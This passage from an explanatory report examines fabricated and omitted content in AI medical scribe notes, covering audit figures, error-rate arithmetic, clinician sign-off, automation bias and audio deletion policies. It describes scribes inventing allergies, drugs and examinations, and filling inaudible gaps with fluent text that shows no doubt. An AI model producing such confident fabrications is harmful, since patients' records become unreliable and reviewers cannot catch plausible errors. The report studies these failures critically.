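The nine scribes are 45% of the products, but the share of notes containing fabricated text could be lower. If every company submitted one note for each of the two recordings, between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes were affected, or 23% to 45%. This overlaps with the range implied by Fox and colleagues' figures, but two conversations are far too few to establish a general rate.

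The drug errors also don't look fully independent. Every scribe received the same recordings, so a single unclear drug name could explain most of the 12 failures. That would still be serious, because doctors mumble drug names in real consultations too.

The test may have made the scribes look better than they were. The companies generated the notes on their own premises. They signed a statement that they had not edited them, but the Auditor General of Ontario points out that they could have processed a recording several times. On the other hand, the approved list took effect in April 2025, so the test is weak evidence of how well the same products work in late 2026.

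In the government's main reply, Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, said that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). Supply Ontario agreed to explore with vendors whether future scribes could require doctors to confirm that they had reviewed a note, but it refused to give accuracy more weight when it scores bids.

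The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, likewise considers the inaccuracies a manageable risk, as long as buyers choose products carefully and people review the notes. This is reasonable if doctors catch most of the errors, but Ontario tested only the drafts and didn't measure how many errors doctors catch.

### From sentences to whole notes

Asgari and colleagues reported a much lower hallucination rate, 1.47%, but this was the share of sentences. They recruited 50 doctors to check notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of test consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in 450 notes.

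The doctors judged that 84 of these 191 sentences could have affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody had corrected them. In one case, GPT-4 invented an urgent referral to the emergency department.

Of the 191 sentences, 82 (0.63% of all sentences) were outright fabrications. Others denied something the patient had said, mixed up two topics, or added a cause nobody had proposed. For example, GPT-4 described a patient's chest pain as "possibly stress related" when the doctor had made no such connection.

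Omissions were more common than hallucinations. The doctors found 1,712 sentences in the transcripts whose content should have been in the notes but was missing. Omissions were less often serious (17%, compared with 44% of hallucinations), but there were still more serious omissions (286) than serious hallucinations (84).

All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company that develops note-writing software for clinicians. They tested an early version of GPT-4, which is far behind current models. GPT-4 worked from prepared transcripts, so the 1.47% excludes anything a speech recogniser might have added.

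A rate of 1.47% seems hard to reconcile with errors in a third of notes, but a note contains many sentences, and each is another opportunity for an error. If the errors occur independently, the chance that a note contains at least one is:

**Chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − error rate)^number of sentences**

For a note with 20 sentences, this gives 1 − 0.9853^20, or about 26%. The notes in the study averaged about 29 sentences, which gives 35%.

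The table sets the 20-sentence note beside the same calculation for Whisper, based on the 1.4% of ten-second clips in which Koenecke and colleagues found invented text:

| Measured rate | What it counts | Size of the whole | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47% | Sentences in a note | 20 sentences | 26% |
| 1.4% | Ten-second segments of a recording | 60 segments (ten minutes) | 57% |

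A company could truthfully advertise that the same scribe puts invented text in "fewer than 2% of sentences" or in "one note in four." A buyer comparing two scribes needs to know whether each company counted sentences or notes.

The 57% applies to transcripts. The share of notes containing text fabricated by the recogniser should be lower, because a note-writing model will usually leave out a stray phrase such as "Thank you for watching".

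Both results in the table are probably too high, even if the rates they start from are correct, because errors tend to occur together. A noisy room or a poor microphone affects the whole recording. One mistake can also lead to others, since a scribe that records a man as a woman will write "she" throughout the note. For the same average rate, this clustering concentrates the errors in fewer notes.

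Asgari and colleagues' data show such clustering. One of the 18 set-ups they tested, which first broke the transcript into facts, produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total.

The notes in Fox and colleagues' study also varied widely. Most had no verified errors, but one had 18. If the 618 findings had been scattered randomly across the notes, about 67% of notes would have contained at least one, compared with the actual 31.3%. Double counting explains part of this difference, because several searches could find the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate that the findings represent about 265 distinct errors, which would affect about 37% of notes if scattered randomly, still somewhat more than the actual 31.3%.

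### What doctors report from real visits

The audits described so far used test conversations. In real clinics, researchers have mostly asked doctors what errors they noticed.

The best study of this kind is the randomised trial that Cheng summarised. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. The physicians used DAX in 33.5% of 24,696 visits and Nabla in 29.5% of 23,653, or about 15,000 visits altogether.

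Nabla reduced the time physicians spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. DAX made no significant difference. The researchers want larger trials to confirm the improvement in burnout.

The physicians rated, on a five-point scale, how often they encountered clinically significant inaccuracies. The averages were 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, which correspond to "occasionally". According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the most common problems were omissions and wrong pronouns.

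These answers can't be converted into an error rate. "Occasionally" might mean once a day to one physician and once a month to another, and nobody compared the notes with recordings. The trial does show that physicians using two major commercial products noticed errors they considered clinically important. It gives no separate figure for fabricated text, and the physicians could not report fabrications they had overlooked.

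*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) followed 31 physicians who used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. The physicians assessed 356 of these notes for accidental additions, omissions, hallucinations and bias. Omissions were the most common problem. Fox and colleagues put them at 18% of notes, so hallucinations must have appeared in fewer than 18%.

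This is close to the 15.4% of notes in which Fox and colleagues found an omission, though the two studies used very different methods. The agreement is encouraging but applies only to omissions. Both figures are probably too low, because Taylor and colleagues relied on what physicians noticed in their own notes and Fox and colleagues used strict reviewers.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* studied a single medical group, where clinicians checked a random selection of their own notes. They found hallucinations infrequent and considered the scribe safe as long as somebody examined every note before submitting it. The paper acknowledges that independent validation is difficult because companies keep the details of their models secret.

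### Do people write more accurate notes?

Doctors forget things, mishear patients and copy old text into new notes, so hospitals need to compare the error rate of AI scribes with that of people. A fair test would have people and AI scribes document the same consultations and judge both sets of notes by the same standard. Fox and colleagues did not include notes written by people, so their study can't show whether AI scribes make the record better or worse.

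Asgari and colleagues did make a small comparison, in which clinicians wrote notes from transcripts. The clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than those from one of the best GPT-4 set-ups, but fewer omissions. (The clinicians' notes seem to be one of the 18 set-ups behind the 1.47%, in which case that figure does not describe GPT-4 alone.)

Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best set-ups make fewer errors than people, but they compare only the serious errors of GPT-4 with all the errors of human writers. An earlier study they cite found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. One of their best set-ups produced one serious hallucination and ten serious omissions in 25 notes. With minor omissions included, it omitted about 3.4 items per note. That is still slightly fewer than four, but different reviewers made the two counts, and a change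 of reviewer can easily produce a larger difference.

Fox and colleagues cite a comparison by another scribe company, in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI-written notes and 20% of the notes physicians had written for the same visits. The 20% may overstate how often physicians invent things. A physician can listen to a patient's chest without commenting on it and correctly write that the lungs are clear, but a reviewer who has only the conversation would find no support for that statement.

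An independent study also found that humans wrote better notes than AI scribes. Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, recorded five simulated primary-care visits. Eleven AI scribes and three clinicians wrote notes from each recording, and six raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them, according to NEJM Clinician. The human notes scored higher in every area, including accuracy and thoroughness. The scribes did especially badly when there was background noise or people wore masks, according to The Hospitalist.

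The clinicians in this study wrote their notes from a recording, with no patient to examine and no others waiting. A doctor who finishes the day's notes in the evening may do worse. The raters scored overall quality, so the results don't show how many invented statements each note contained. The scoring system may also be unreliable, since Fox and colleagues cite a study of emergency-department notes in which two raters' scores barely agreed when they used the original version.

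Doctors can also record examinations that did not take place. Many record systems let a doctor insert a standard paragraph with a few keystrokes, and American doctors may earn more for a longer note. Carl Berdahl, an emergency physician at Cedars-Sinai in California, was concerned that this made notes inaccurate, so his team used observers to compare notes with what doctors did. He describes the study in *How Often Does Doctor’s Note Match What Happens in Exam Room?*. A doctor who inserts a standard paragraph at least knows whether the examination happened, unlike an AI scribe that invents one for a telephone call.

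On current evidence, people probably write somewhat better notes than AI scribes when they have time to concentrate. It is uncertain whether they invent less, because the two direct comparisons disagree and both come from companies that sell scribes. It is also unclear whether people still write better notes in a busy clinic, where they may write them in a hurry, hours later.

### Known harm to patients

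Very little evidence links invented text in AI scribes' notes to patient injuries. Reviewers call an error "major" or "critical" if it could affect a patient's care, but they have not followed patients to find out whether it did.

In the trial by Lukac and colleagues, physicians reported one adverse event, which was mild, across about 15,000 scribe-assisted visits. This is some evidence that the tools do not often cause immediate and obvious harm, but it is much weaker evidence about delayed harm. An invented aspirin allergy might have no effect until years later, when the patient arrives at a different hospital with chest pain and doctors withhold aspirin. A two-month trial would miss that, and the doctors treating the heart attack would have no particular reason to suspect the scribe.

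Few researchers have looked for harm systematically. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of AI-written medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies. Only one analysed the risks to patient safety.

In *AI Scribes*, the Australian researchers Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) acknowledge that scribes save time, make clinicians feel less burdened and often produce notes of reasonable quality. But they regard the safety of scribes as an urgent, unanswered question. To answer it, they argue, researchers need to compare outcomes for patients whose doctors use a scribe with outcomes for patients whose doctors take notes in other ways.

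## Why do invented sentences get past the people who check them?

Companies and governments usually respond to findings like these by pointing out that a clinician reads and signs off every draft before it enters the record. To find an invented sentence, the clinician has to notice something odd about it or remember that nobody said it. Both are difficult because invented sentences are often fluent and fit the consultation, and the clinician may have begun to mix up conversations by the end of a busy clinic.

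### Odd words and fluent sentences

Invented sentences are harder to catch when they are plausible. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a scribe working in Dutch turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into *plantenzorg* ("plant care"), and nebivolol, a heart medicine, into a statement that the patient "reports no fun". Those errors are obvious, but the invented line "Advice: continue chemotherapy", from the same clinic, is grammatical and medically sensible. The cardiologists caught it, perhaps because they rarely advise anyone about chemotherapy, but it would look routine in an oncologist's letter.

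Research on dictated notes from before AI scribes gives some idea of how much this difference matters. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes that American doctors dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software produced the first version, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed the result. The researchers made their own transcript of each recording and counted the errors left at each stage.

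| Type of error | Recogniser's version | After the transcriptionist | After the doctor | Reduction at the doctor's review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense (words with no clear relation to those spoken) | 574 | 31 | 12 | 61% |
| Unclear pronunciation | 1,489 | 99 | 58 | 41% |
| Missing words | 2,829 | 174 | 133 | 24% |
| Added words | 2,200 | 99 | 81 | 18% |
| All errors, including other types | 8,161 | 461 | 328 | 29% |

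Transcriptionists in this kind of service normally work with the recording playing, and here they removed 93% to 96% of each type listed. The doctors typically signed about a day later, and they removed most of the remaining nonsense but fewer than a fifth of the added words.

One would expect this if readers find errors mainly because they look odd. But many of the added words were probably trivial, and the doctors may have left them in on purpose. The doctors did better on errors that could affect care, which fell from 41 to 21. The study also counts added words of any kind, and probably few of these were whole invented sentences.

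One error that survived checking was an omission. A doctor dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The recogniser left out "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The signed note therefore had the patient taking the drug every four hours, and the sentence read perfectly normally without the missing words.

Doctors also sign reports with errors that a careful reader could see. *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports* (du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher, 2015) examined 300 reports that radiologists at a South African hospital had dictated to speech recognition software, edited and signed. One reader found errors in 25.6% of the reports, and 9.6% had errors that senior radiologists considered clinically significant. The reader appears to have worked from the text alone, so the count probably leaves out wrong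 sentences that read well.

Doctors may not realise how many errors they miss. In a survey that du Toit and colleagues cite, most radiologists in one department estimated that fewer than 10% of their reports contained errors, but the department's actual rate was 22%.

These older results describe a review that should be easier than checking a scribe's note, because the doctors had composed the sentences themselves.

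### No sign of doubt

A human transcriptionist who can't make out a word can leave a gap, so the doctor can see where to look. For example, one note in the study by Zhou and colleagues contains the phrase "no foreign ??__?? was identified".

The scribes that Fox and colleagues audited often filled such gaps instead of marking them as unknown. When an answer was inaudible, one scribe invented an aspirin allergy, which looked like any other allergy entry. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes marked something as unknown, so we can't tell from their audit how strong this tendency is.

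Fluent wording may make readers more confident in what they read. The University of Wollongong's *Some clinicians are using AI to write health records* warns that generative AI often presents its errors very convincingly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent language makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer, but found no study that tested this directly.

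Invented details can be as convincing as the style they are written in. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports that hallucinations could include plausible diagnoses or symptoms that nobody had discussed. In one of Fox and colleagues' consultations, a doctor asked whether a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that explanation as part of the current visit. Another note added that the symptoms were affecting the patient's sleep. Doctors hear and say such things every day, so they would be much more likely to notice the temperature of 13.7°C that one scribe entered among a patient's vital signs.

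A single wrong word can be just as hard to notice. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an AI summary that called the narrowing of a patient's heart valve "severe" when it was "moderate". In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, an AI scribe recorded a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it was not.

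Sometimes a reader can identify an invented statement only by checking the source. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* gives an example from a simulated patient record. An AI summary stated that a doctor had increased the dose of a diabetes medicine because the patient's blood sugar was getting worse, which would have looked like careful documentation to someone without the full record. A clinician who checked the record found that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the medicine, and that the repeat blood test had not yet been done.

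### Checking from memory

If nothing in the draft looks wrong, the doctor has to check it against her memory. Using a scribe may make that harder. The University of Edinburgh review of 27 articles found that taking notes by hand helps clinicians reason about a case, and that leaving this work to a scribe can reduce their recall. Some clinicians reported not recognising their own notes or not remembering the patient at the next visit, though these individual reports don't show how common the problem is.

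Hassey and Gooch (2026) make a similar argument from general practice in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*. They accept that AI scribes save time but worry that doctors lose some of the moments when they think about the patient. Gooch has stopped using his scribe.

Doctors also like scribes because the software records things they would forget. A clinician in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* mentions details "I might have forgotten to include if the AI had not captured them". But this makes a doctor's memory a weaker check on the draft. If she finds a detail she doesn't remember, she can't tell from memory alone whether she forgot it or the scribe invented it.

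Signing the note immediately should help, although du Toit and colleagues mention that errors may be harder to detect straight after dictation. This may be because people tend to read what they meant to say. A doctor checking a scribe's draft may be less affected because she did not write it.

Checking also takes time. Hassey and Gooch cite an NHS evaluation of more than 17,000 patient encounters, in which scribes saved two to three minutes per consultation. A note of about 29 sentences, the average in Asgari and colleagues' study, might contain 400 words and take two minutes to read at 200 words a minute. The reported saving presumably accounts for whatever checking the doctors did, but a doctor who has been skimming the drafts would lose much of her saving if she started to read them closely.

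### Trust after a run of good drafts

Checking usually finds nothing important. In Asgari and colleagues' test, about one sentence in 155 contained a hallucination that could have affected the patient's care. Fox and colleagues report a concern raised at a workshop of Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable.

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Checking a note takes similar extra effort, because a reviewer can accept a sentence without doing anything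 but may have to search the transcript to challenge it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the effect can be among specialists. The researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category for how suspicious the image looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

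| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They also had the image in front of them, whereas a doctor who signs a note no longer has the conversation to check it against. On the other hand, rating a mammogram requires a difficult judgement, while a doctor may know for certain that she never examined a patient's heart. The percentages therefore can't predict how many errors doctors would miss in a scribe's note.

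A doctor who knows that software wrote a draft, and distrusts software, may still accept an invented sentence in it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that tested whether labelling advice as AI-generated changed how people used it. People had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the participants less accurate whichever label it had.

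### Errors that doctors and patients notice

Doctors notice many errors. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* (August 2025) surveyed 1,003 British GPs recruited through an online network for doctors. Of the 141 who used an AI scribe, 32% (45 GPs) said that errors occurred often or always, including 14% (20 GPs) who reported errors with significant to critical implications. Yet 55% of users rated the scribe's documentation better than standard notes, and 80% said they spent less time on documentation.

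These answers are compatible if the GPs corrected most of the errors quickly and valued the rest of the draft. The 32% is a share of GPs, not of notes, and leaves out any errors they missed. The GPs reported errors most often in consultations with several people, complicated histories or languages other than English. It is also harder to remember who said what in such conversations.

When a doctor misses an error, the patient may find it. Healthwatch, England's patient watchdog, collected 44 stories about AI scribes in 2026 and heard from several patients who had noticed mistakes that staff missed. One patient, who works in healthcare, found a misdiagnosis in a summary. The clinic eventually corrected it but told the patient it was a typo. Another patient found a clinic letter more accurate than some earlier ones. People chose whether to send in a story, so the collection can't show how common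 either experience is.

The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes four more cases that the Guardian reported from Healthwatch England in August 2026. Only one appears to involve fabricated text.

| What the scribe wrote | What the doctor or test result had said | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| The patient had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis | "Null demyelination" | Omission of one word |
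| A drug with a similar name | The drug that the doctor had prescribed | Probably mistranscription |
| Nothing about a repeat prescription for migraine medicine | The patient should ask for one | Omission |
| The patient should continue taking Prozac | The doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it | Fabricated text |

The Prozac case doesn't fit The Next Web's comment that nobody in these cases was misled by a hallucinated fact. The scribe could have taken the drug's name from the patient's record, if it had access, but it would still have invented the instruction to continue taking it.

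Omitting "null" probably did more immediate harm than inventing the instruction about Prozac, because the clinic told the patient about nerve damage that the test had not found. Both wrong sentences were fluent, so nothing in their wording would have alerted a reviewer.

A similar error in Australia reached a patient's family doctor. Rebecca Green let her urologist use an AI scribe at their first appointment. The urologist's letter to her family doctor later said that she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, and suggested that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. Green says she has never taken them. Cockburn (2026) first reported the case in *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated*, which the Australian broadcaster ABC published on 13 August. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*,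 retells the case from ABC's reporting.

Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a reference to illegal drugs could affect her case. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter. She could not establish how the claim got there, but thought it came from an error in dictation or transcription.

Gefen calls the claim fabricated, though the scribe could also have mistranscribed a word and generated a sentence around it. Either way, the link to the bleeding made the false statement seem medically relevant. A specialist who skimmed the letter would have found a coherent explanation of a symptom she already knew about.

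These cases show only the errors that a clinician missed and a patient then recognised. Patients never see the errors that clinicians correct before signing a draft, and patients who don't read their letters may never find the errors in them. Patients may also not know to look for a scribe's mistakes. Healthwatch commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026. Nearly 90% of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the past year were unaware of a scribe being used, although many of those appointments may not have involved one.

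### Is sign-off an adequate safeguard?

Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical director at the scribe company Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that clinicians can do this job if they are trained to read the output critically, and that the missing safeguard is this training, not regulation. Heidi has an interest in this answer, and 86% of the scribe users in the British survey used its product.

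Some evidence supports sign-off. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* cites earlier work showing that clinicians frequently edit the drafts, so they don't simply approve them as written. In the study of dictated notes, the doctors' review halved the number of clinically significant errors that remained after a professional had corrected the text. Patients value the check too. In Healthwatch's poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the clinician clearly committed to checking the content.

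But frequent editing doesn't mean that clinicians remove the invented sentences. A doctor can shorten a long history, correct a drug's name and still leave in an invented symptom. Even if doctors caught half of the serious hallucinations in Asgari and colleagues' test, about nine would remain in every 100 notes. This is only an illustration, because newer models may make fewer serious errors and doctors may catch more or less than half.

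Training may help less than Cooper hopes. The South African radiologists had to complete training, including detailed instruction in proofreading, before they could use the recogniser. A quarter of their signed reports still contained errors, and senior radiologists did no better than junior ones. Four years later, 24.3% of signed reports contained errors.

More specific training might work better. Fox and colleagues advise clinicians to check whether:

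- the allergies and medicines match what people said
- the patient's name and sex have a source
- any recorded examination could have taken place
- the diagnosis the doctor gave aloud is in the note
- plans appear as plans and not as completed acts.

*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* adds social circumstances, normal findings and patient-reported symptoms to the list of details to check, because the scribes it studied left these out most often. Such lists direct attention to the likely errors, but a doctor who follows one may read the rest of the note less carefully.

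Software could do part of the checking. In a companion paper to Fox and colleagues' audit, language models compared notes with their transcripts. The models distinguished notes with added or altered content from clean ones well, scoring 0.79 to 0.94 on a measure where 0.5 equals guessing, but they scored only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing content. An automated reviewer could help most with text that the note-writing model invented, but it would still miss the speech recogniser's inventions because those would already be in the transcript.

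The scribe could also leave doubtful passages blank, but clinicians can misread a blank. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which 259 US clinicians made treatment decisions. Wrong AI predictions made them less accurate. When the researchers withheld those predictions, accuracy partly recovered, but clinicians became more likely to undertreat patients who needed help. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Writing "answer inaudible" in the allergy section should carry less of this risk than leaving the section empty.

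Fox and colleagues expect fluent errors to survive review, but they say they inferred this from the form of the errors. They did not measure how many errors clinicians catch before signing a record, and they call such a study the obvious next step.

On present evidence, sign-off is useful for catching errors that look wrong or contradict something the doctor clearly remembers, but there is much less reason to trust it to catch a plausible false sentence about a minor detail. The Ontario government says practitioners will review every note, so patients know who is responsible for the errors but not how many will remain.

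### Readers who cannot compare the text with the sound

The clinician who signs the note took part in the conversation, but other readers have only the text. In Burke and Schellmann's investigation, Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs a technology access programme at Gallaudet University, pointed out that deaf and hard-of-hearing people can't identify fabricated text in captions when it is mixed in with everything else.

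A hearing viewer who sees the caption "Thank you for watching" during a silence knows at once that it is wrong. A deaf viewer may suspect the phrase because it fits few situations. But if the invented sentence is about the subject of the conversation, a deaf viewer doesn't have that clue and may reply to something nobody said.

Patients with a communication disability may recognise an error in their own notes and still find it hard to persuade anyone to correct it. One such person wrote to Healthwatch that their AI-generated notes matched neither their memory of the appointment nor what they had meant to say. They also felt that GPs were unwilling to accommodate their communication needs.

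A doctor who opens the file years later is in much the same position as the deaf viewer. The doctor did not hear the consultation, so has to trust that the colleague who signed the note checked it.

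## What is lost when the recording is deleted?

A doctor who doubts a sentence in an old note could check it against the recording of the consultation, but the recording is usually gone by then. Some products never store one. In 2024 Martin Raison, Nabla's chief technology officer, said the company's scribe erased the audio for "data safety reasons". William Saunders, the former OpenAI engineer, thought this could be worrying if clinicians had no recording to check the transcript against. "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth," he told Burke and Schellmann.

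Nabla replied that its clinicians had overwhelmingly advised against storing every recording, and that doing so by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. Clinicians can let Nabla store the audio of a particular visit for later review if their employer allows it and the patient consents. The company added that clinicians check the note soon after the visit, when they remember it as well as they would if they were writing the note themselves. But a doctor checking a draft may leave in a statement she doesn't remember, which she would have left out if she had written the note from memory.

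### What vendors keep, and who can listen

Nabla still states on its trust page that it stores no audio by default. *All you need to know about Nabla's privacy and security features* (Baudelaire, 2023) explains that the software processes audio in small chunks and discards each one, so a complete recording never exists. A clinician who wants the audio stored therefore presumably has to arrange it before the visit, when she can't know whether the transcript will contain an error. Nabla keeps transcripts and notes for 14 days by default, and backups for another seven. It warns in its *Storage Policy* that it can't retrieve a visit after deletion.

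Microsoft keeps recordings for longer, but some users can't hear them. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* says in one answer that the company doesn't retain audio after processing, and in another that it retains audio for up to 90 days. The second is probably right, because Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot* also gives 90 days. In either case, nurses can't play the audio back, so they can't check the transcript against it even though they are responsible for the record. They can read the transcript during their current shift, or for 48 hours according to Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot FAQs (nurse managers)*. A few Microsoft employees may access recordings to resolve support requests or to check accuracy while improving the company's models.

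Abridge lets clinicians listen to the recording, and its customers commonly keep the audio for a month. UC Davis Health's *Clinical Note-Taking Technology* and UCHealth's *Automated appointment notes from your provider* both give patients a retention period of 30 days. According to CPCMG's *Ambient Documentation (Abridge)*, the medical group also deletes transcripts after 30 days, which leaves time for quality checks.

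Other vendors' policies range from almost immediate deletion to no deletion by default. EverHealth deletes the audio as soon as the clinician finalises the note. Heidi lets customers choose to keep transcripts and notes for 1 to 90 days, according to its *What is Data Storage in Healthcare?* Athelas' scribe keeps audio and transcripts until the customer sets a limit, according to the company's *Scribe retention policy*. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of vendors' practices by Gerke and Simon, who found no common standard.

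Hospitals rarely publish their own policies. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025) is a patient group's summary of an article by Katherine Goodman and Daniel Morgan in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It reports that most US institutions, and perhaps all, delete the transcript once the note is final, and that many never receive the audio from the vendor. Goodman and Morgan based this on conversations with colleagues and discussions in professional networks, not on a survey. CPCMG keeps transcripts for 30 days, which suggests that at least some organisations wait longer.

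### How an invented drug passes the check

Suppose a doctor asks a patient with a sore knee whether she takes any regular medicines. The patient shakes her head, the doctor types for 20 seconds without speaking, and the recogniser fills the pause with a likely answer.

| Stage | Content or result |
|---|---|
| Recording | The doctor's question, then 20 seconds of typing |
| Transcript | The doctor's question, then "Just ibuprofen, most days." |
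| Draft note | "Regular medicines: ibuprofen, most days." |
| Comparison of the note with the transcript | They match, so the statement passes |
| Comparison of the transcript with the recording | Nobody answers the question, so the statement fails |

Nabla's automatic check, which compares each fact with the transcript and the patient's existing data, would pass the ibuprofen too. Even if ibuprofen were missing from the patient's medication list, that would not indicate an error, because people buy it without a prescription. If her kidney function later declines, a doctor could blame a drug the patient has never taken.

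A more careful reader or a better language model would make the same mistake, because the transcript doesn't contain the information needed to correct it. The effect of any check on the odds that somebody really spoke a sentence is:

**Odds after the check = odds before × P(pass | spoken) / P(pass | invented)**

Suppose that people really spoke 99 of every 100 statements in the transcripts, so the odds that a given statement was spoken are 99 to 1. A checker who sees only the transcript will pass spoken and invented statements equally often, because they look the same, so the odds for a statement that passes are still 99 to 1. A checker who listens to the audio might pass 98% of the spoken statements but only 5% of the invented ones, which would raise those odds to about 1,940 to 1.

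Transcribing a recording twice, as Koenecke and colleagues did, can expose invented words that change between runs, but both runs need the audio. A vendor could make a second transcript before deleting the recording and keep both transcripts. It could also save the output of a voice activity detector, which in this case would show 20 seconds without speech. Either record would preserve some evidence without preserving anyone's voice, but neither can be made after the audio is deleted.

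### What nobody can check afterwards

The doctor in this example can still ask the patient whether she takes ibuprofen. Whether she takes it matters more for her treatment than whether she said so on a particular day. But many statements in a note have no second source. If a patient's pain turns out to be serious, doctors may need to know what she said about it at the first visit, and both she and the doctor may have forgotten.

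Without the recording, a patient who disputes a note has only her memory to set against a signed document. In Rebecca Green's case, a recording could have shown whether anyone said something that sounded like a reference to psychedelic mushrooms. A recording can also help a doctor, for example when a patient denies receiving a warning documented in the note.

Without the recording, a hospital can no longer audit the speech recogniser. If the note-writing model adds invented text to six notes in every 100 and the recogniser adds it to another three, an auditor who compares notes with transcripts will find the first six but count the other three as correct, because those notes match their transcripts. The hospital will then believe the rate is 6% when it is 9%.

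Once the transcript is deleted too, the hospital can only compare the draft note with the signed one, if it still has both. Clinicians' manual edits and written feedback don't capture the errors they missed, which are the ones that reach the record. Nabla monitors its product partly through these edits and feedback, though it describes the result as "a precise measure of real-world performance".

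This is one reason the true error rate in ordinary clinics is still unknown. According to IPCSG's summary, Goodman and Morgan found a lack of peer-reviewed studies of real visits that measure how often scribes' notes contain hallucinations or whether clinicians catch them. They argue that researchers could measure the notes against properly validated transcripts. But validating a transcript requires the audio, so keeping only the transcripts would not be enough.

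A hospital that routinely deletes recordings can still compare notes with audio if it asks a group of patients for permission to record their visits and keep the recordings. But it has to plan this in advance. If a software update makes the recogniser worse in March and somebody notices in June, a hospital that deletes audio after 30 days can no longer use the recordings from March to find the affected notes.

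Transcripts can also preserve details that a note correctly leaves out. Goodman and Morgan describe a hypothetical patient whose back pain feels "like fire across the side", hurts to touch and doesn't get worse with movement. The scribe's note records only musculoskeletal back pain and a plan for physiotherapy. Nothing in the note is invented, but it omits the patient's own words, which might lead another doctor to consider shingles without a rash.

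### The case for deletion

Data protection law in Britain and the European Union requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need, for no longer than they need it. Much of what is said in a consultation is not needed by anyone. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that doctors have traditionally left asides and off-the-record remarks out of the file. An AI scribe records them, along with what patients say about relatives and friends, who have not agreed to it.

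Recordings can be extremely private, and if a recorded therapy session leaks, correcting a file can't undo the harm. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that mental health providers increasingly record conversations with AI tools, and that this worries patients and practitioners. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health organisation, announced in 2024 that it would offer the AI tool Abridge to its clinicians, including those in mental health.

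A recording can still identify a patient after the name is removed. The privacy commissioner of Ontario, quoted in *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026), considers voice recordings "virtually impossible to de-identify" because software can recognise a speaker from the voice alone.

The longer a clinic keeps its recordings, the more a breach could expose. A clinic that records 100 visits a day holds about 100 recordings if it deletes them after a day, 3,000 if it deletes them after 30 days, 9,000 after 90 days and 36,500 after a year. If it never deletes them, the number keeps growing. Security is therefore a very strong argument against permanent storage, but a weaker one against keeping recordings for a few days.

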